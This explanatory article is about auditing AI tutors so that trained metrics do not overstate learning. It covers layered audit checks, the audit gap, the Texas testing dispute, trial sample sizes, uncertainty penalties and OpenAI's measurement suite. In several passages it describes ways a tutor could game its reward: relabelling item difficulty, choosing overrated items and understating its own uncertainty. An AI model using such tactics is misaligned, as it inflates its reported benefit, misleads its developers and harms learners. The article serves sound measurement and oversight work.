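An audit test is an independent measurement that the AI system does not choose, score or train on. Developers can build one from several checks that each remove a different error. Suppose an AI tutor reports that its users gained 2.0 logits over a term, when its teaching produced a gain of only 0.2. The table shows how the measured gain might fall as the developer adds the checks one by one.

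| Check added | Error it removes | Gain still measured |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.0 |
| Difficulty fixed before the tutor acts | The tutor labels later items as too hard (0.4) | 1.6 |
| Items drawn at random from a reserved pool | The tutor tests users on items it overrates (0.5) | 1.1 |
| Scoring by a separate party | Marking becomes more lenient (0.2) | 0.9 |
| Delayed test without help | Hints and short-term memory raise results (0.5) | 0.4 |
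| Randomly chosen group without the tutor | Users also learn at school (0.2) | 0.2 |

The developer estimates each item's difficulty from people's answers before the tutor starts, then locks the values. The tutor can then no longer raise a user's estimated ability by changing the difficulty labels. But the locked values still contain errors, and a tutor that picks the test items can choose ones whose difficulty is overestimated, which inflates the user's estimated ability. A locked value also goes out of date if the item leaks, as happens with anchor items.

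A reserved pool is a set of items that the tutor never sees. If the first and last tests both draw from it at random, errors in its difficulty values cancel on average. The items become less well hidden as the pool is used, because people who have just taken a test may ask the tutor about its questions, and those questions then enter the tutor's logs. The pool also needs to be large, because with ten-item tests and a pool of 200, about four in ten users would see at least one item twice.

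If a separate marker doesn't know whether an answer came from the first test or the last, the marker can't favour later answers. Another language model used as the marker may make the same mistakes as the tutor. Even a perfect marker will give full credit for a correct answer copied from a chatbot, so users also have to take the test without help.

Waiting some weeks before the final test removes the effect of short-term memory, but some users won't come back. Suppose half the users gained 0.6 logits and half gained nothing, an average of 0.3. If 90% of the users who gained and 50% of the others return for the test, the measured average is 0.39.

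A comparison group accounts for school lessons, regression to the mean and anything else that would have happened anyway. The comparison measures only the effect of what differs between the two groups, which in the Taipei trial was the choice of problems. It fails if people in the group without the tutor find a similar tutor elsewhere.

### The audit gap

A developer can measure how far training has distorted a measure by comparing it with an audit test:

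audit gap = gain on the trained measure − gain on the audit test

Both gains must be measured in the same people, over the same period and on the same scale. In the example, a test with the first four checks shows a gain of 0.4 logits, so the audit gap is 1.6 logits. The comparison group shows that the tutor caused only half of the 0.4-logit gain.

A gap can appear without any training. In the earlier example, where a company kept the best of 20 tutor versions, an accurate audit would find a gap of 0.53 logits (0.59 reported minus 0.06 true), although no version had learned to exploit anything.

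For this reason, a change in the gap during training is more informative than its size at any one time. Suppose the reported gain rises from 0.3 to 0.9 logits, while the gain on the audit test rises from 0.2 to 0.25. The gap has grown from 0.1 to 0.65, so almost none of the apparent improvement carried over to the audit test.

### Texas in the 1990s

Schools faced this problem before AI tutors did. In the 1990s, Texas judged pupils, teachers and schools by a state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected some teachers' pay. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

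*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the rise in state test scores with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which carried no rewards or penalties. Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of white fourth-graders rose by 0.13 standard deviations on NAEP and 0.31 on the state test, an audit gap of 0.18. Pupils of colour gained 0.15 on NAEP and up to 0.49 on the state test, a gap of up to 0.34.

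Fourth-grade mathematics scores improved much more on NAEP, by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations, and clearly faster than in the country as a whole. Gains on the state test were larger still. These figures don't give an exact gap because the NAEP results cover 1992 to 1996 and the state results cover 1994 to 1998.

The choice of test also changed the conclusion about inequality. The score gap between white and black pupils shrank substantially on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP. By 1998, the gap on the state test was about half as large as on NAEP.

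The state test already had some of the checks in the table. The state marked the answers itself, and it used unreleased trial questions to keep the difficulty steady from year to year. But teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state also published the questions afterwards, and the next year's questions looked much the same. Klein and colleagues did not establish why the results diverged, but they thought it plausible that schools were drilling pupils on the kinds of question in the state test.

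NAEP was harder to drill for because people other than the class teacher administered it and each pupil answered only a sample of the questions, which let the whole test cover more of the subject. This design gives no scores for individual pupils or schools, so NAEP is unsuitable for rewarding them and they have little reason to game it.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that scores should be expected to rise more on a test that follows the state's curriculum than on a general one. On this view, part of the audit gap was real learning that NAEP did not cover. Klein and colleagues doubted that reading and mathematics could differ so much between Texas and the rest of the country. Neither side could tell how much of the gap came from real learning and how much from test preparation. Testing the Texas curriculum with new questions in an unfamiliar format would have helped, because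 pupils who knew the material should have done well on them too.

A few months earlier, another report from RAND, the research organisation where Klein worked, had praised Texas. That report used seven NAEP tests from 1990 to 1996 and adjusted for pupils' backgrounds. Klein and colleagues used different results and did not adjust for background. The two reports conflict over whether Texas improved faster than other states. They conflict less over the audit gap, since a state can improve faster than others while its own test exaggerates the improvement.

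Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. School averages on these tests correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.88, but with the state test at only −0.07 to 0.21. This is weak evidence about Texas as a whole, because the 20 schools were a small, unrepresentative sample. In these schools, poverty also lacked its usual link to low scores on the state test, but Education Next reports a strong link across all Texas schools.

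Haney (2000), in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*, compared results on the state's graduation test with results on a college readiness test. Between 1994 and 1997, the share of students passing all parts of the graduation test rose by 20%, while the share passing all parts of the college readiness test fell from 65.2% to 43.3%. These pass rates may cover different students, so a change in who took each test could explain some of the contrast. Haney also attributed much of the rise on the graduation test to students who dropped out or were exempt. Toenjes and Dworkin (2002), in *Are increasing test scores in Texas really a myth*, used the same data and method and concluded that this explanation was wrong. An audit avoids such disputes only if it tests the same people as the measure it is checking.

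### What does an audit cost?

The number of people an audit needs depends on the size of the effect it has to detect. For two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and the usual 5% significance threshold, a common approximation is:

people in each group = 16 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. Chung and colleagues found an effect of 0.15 in Taipei, for which the formula gives 711 people in each group. (The 16 is rounded up from 15.7, which would give 698.) Their analysis had 770 students in total, and a trial of that size would detect a real effect of 0.15 only a little more than half the time.

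| Effect (standard deviations) | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 178 |
| 0.15 | 711 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 |

Comparing two versions of a tutor usually requires more participants than comparing one version with no tutor. If one version raises scores by 0.15 standard deviations and another by 0.10, the developer has to detect a difference of 0.05, which takes 6,400 people per group.

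A pre-test can reduce the number of users the audit needs. If pre-test and final scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the pre-test cuts the required sample from 711 users per group to about 363. Without that adjustment, if a quarter of the users skip the delayed test, the developer has to start with 948 per group to end up with 711, and the people who stay may still differ between the groups.

An audit can therefore check an average effect even when it can't supply a reliable reward for one user. With one person in each group, the standard error of the difference is 1.41 standard deviations, more than nine times the effect in Taipei, so a tutor's reward for each user's result would mostly reflect chance.

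In principle, training could still work with such a noisy reward, since random errors cancel over enough users, but the trials would take too long. If a developer made 100 successive changes to a tutor and tested each one in a trial of 1,422 people, with a final test a month later, the work would take more than eight years and 142,200 people. It is more practical to train on a quicker measure and use such a trial to audit an occasional version.

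Audits can also mislead a developer who uses them to choose the best version of a model. If 20 equally good versions each had 711 users, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.07 standard deviations better than the average by luck alone. The developer should test the chosen version again, on new people and with new items, before reporting its benefit.

### Rewards that subtract uncertainty

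A developer can also make the reward itself more cautious:

reward = estimated gain − k × standard error

The constant k sets the size of the penalty. In the earlier example of a learner who gained 1.02 logits, the standard error was 1.02 with ten items per test and 0.32 with 100. If k is 1, the reward is zero for the short tests and 0.70 for the long ones, so the tutor gets little reward for a lucky result on a short quiz.

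The penalty does not correct for errors in the difficulty values if the developer calculates the standard error as though those values were exact. Suppose the tutor can test users on 20 groups of new items, whose difficulty ratings have typical errors of 0.3 logits, or on 20 well-calibrated groups with errors of 0.05. Choosing the most overrated group inflates the measured benefit by an average of 0.56 logits among the new items and 0.09 among the calibrated ones. If the developer includes these errors in the penalty and sets k to 2, the penalty subtracts 0.60 for the new items and 0.10 for the calibrated ones, which removes the new items' advantage. But if every group had errors of 0.3, the penalty would subtract 0.60 from each, and the most overrated group would still score highest.

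The method also depends on a good estimate of uncertainty. A developer might ask several language models to rate each item and treat their disagreement as the likely error. This estimate would probably be too low, because models often make the same mistakes. A system that estimates its own uncertainty could earn more reward by understating it. The penalty for uncertainty can also discourage a tutor from teaching new topics or unusual learners, because it has little data on them.

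### Did simulated gains survive trials with students?

Using simulated students costs far less than an audit, so many developers rely on them. Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin (2025) report in *Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education* that 37 of 80 publications on reinforcement learning in education used only simulated data or existing records of students' work.

They also cite a review of trials in which reinforcement learning chose lessons or exercises for real learners. In 21 studies, over half of the total, it beat every alternative tested. But many of the alternatives were weak. Of the 24 studies that found a benefit for at least some learners, 17 compared the system only with a random order or other automated methods that had no record of success.

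Results were worse in classrooms than in laboratories. Of 15 classroom studies, three found a clear advantage and four found one only for weaker students. The method did best on narrow tasks such as learning foreign vocabulary, where psychologists already had good models of memory and forgetting.

In several of the studies that found no advantage, a simulation had predicted one. These simulations relied on a single model of how students learn, which overestimated the benefit. Testing a teaching method on several models is safer, but one method that did well on several still failed to beat the ordinary sequence in class. The students and the order of the problems both differed from those in the earlier data.

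Riedmann and colleagues ran their own trial with 56 primary-school pupils, who used a reading app for five weeks. After a wrong answer, a cartoon owl gave encouragement, a hint or the solution. Reinforcement learning chose the response for some pupils, and expert-written rules chose it for the rest. Reading improved in both groups with no significant difference between them, and motivation fell in both. With about 28 pupils per group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.76 standard deviations or more, so it does not rule out a modest benefit from reinforcement learning.

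Simulation can still show which designs are worth a trial. *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning* (2026) uses it to compare different levels of learner choice before anyone tests them in a classroom.

### OpenAI's Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite

In March 2026, OpenAI announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, which it developed with the University of Tartu in Estonia and Stanford University's SCALE Initiative. The suite has five parts. One is a set of instructions that changes how ChatGPT teaches, which is meant to improve the product rather than measure it. Three are automatic tools that analyse students' conversations. The fifth is a set of established tests of abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory, which students take in ChatGPT before, during and after their access to it. Schools can add exam scores,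 attendance and classroom observations.

The exam scores come closest to an audit test, because ChatGPT neither sets nor marks the exams. The established tests have fixed content from outside OpenAI, but the company's announcement does not specify who scores them or how the company prevents students from getting help.

The researchers are validating the suite in Estonia with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes a large randomised trial, run by the University of Tartu with Stanford and OpenAI, whose data include students' chat logs. If the researchers assigned students individually to two equal groups and tested them all, they could detect an average effect as small as 0.04 standard deviations. Assigning whole schools would make the trial less sensitive, because students at the same school tend to be alike.

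No published results yet show that the suite measures learning accurately. When the suite launched, Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* pointed out the lack of long-term findings. OpenAI's November 2026 report on its work with governments still contains no measured learning outcomes, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary. The first-year figures from Estonia are mostly teachers' own reports, such as an estimated saving of 1.8 hours a week, and satisfaction ratings, such as the 3.07 out of 5 that students gave their learning app. OpenAI states in the report that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning.

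After its trial of study mode produced mixed results on ordinary exams, OpenAI argued that existing measures were insufficient and devised a new one. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* questions both the validity of a measure created in this way and the intentions behind it.

OpenAI reasonably argues for measuring more than exam results, since a student could score well and still become less persistent or more dependent on help. It plans to release the suite publicly. Stanford SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education* describes a wider research network whose outside researchers will develop shared measures and publish their methods. OpenAI acknowledges there that the evidence on AI and learning is "early and mixed".

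Outside partners and published methods can answer much of the objection if the partners control the test items and the analysis, and can publish results that OpenAI dislikes. Other researchers could use the published methods to repeat the work and find errors. The partners would have to keep the reserved test items private, or developers could train on those items.

Validation in Estonia would still apply only to the models that students used there. Scores that track learning now may stop tracking it if OpenAI trains later models to raise them. Each new model would need an audit with tests from outside the suite. In its November report, OpenAI recommends that governments require independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse.
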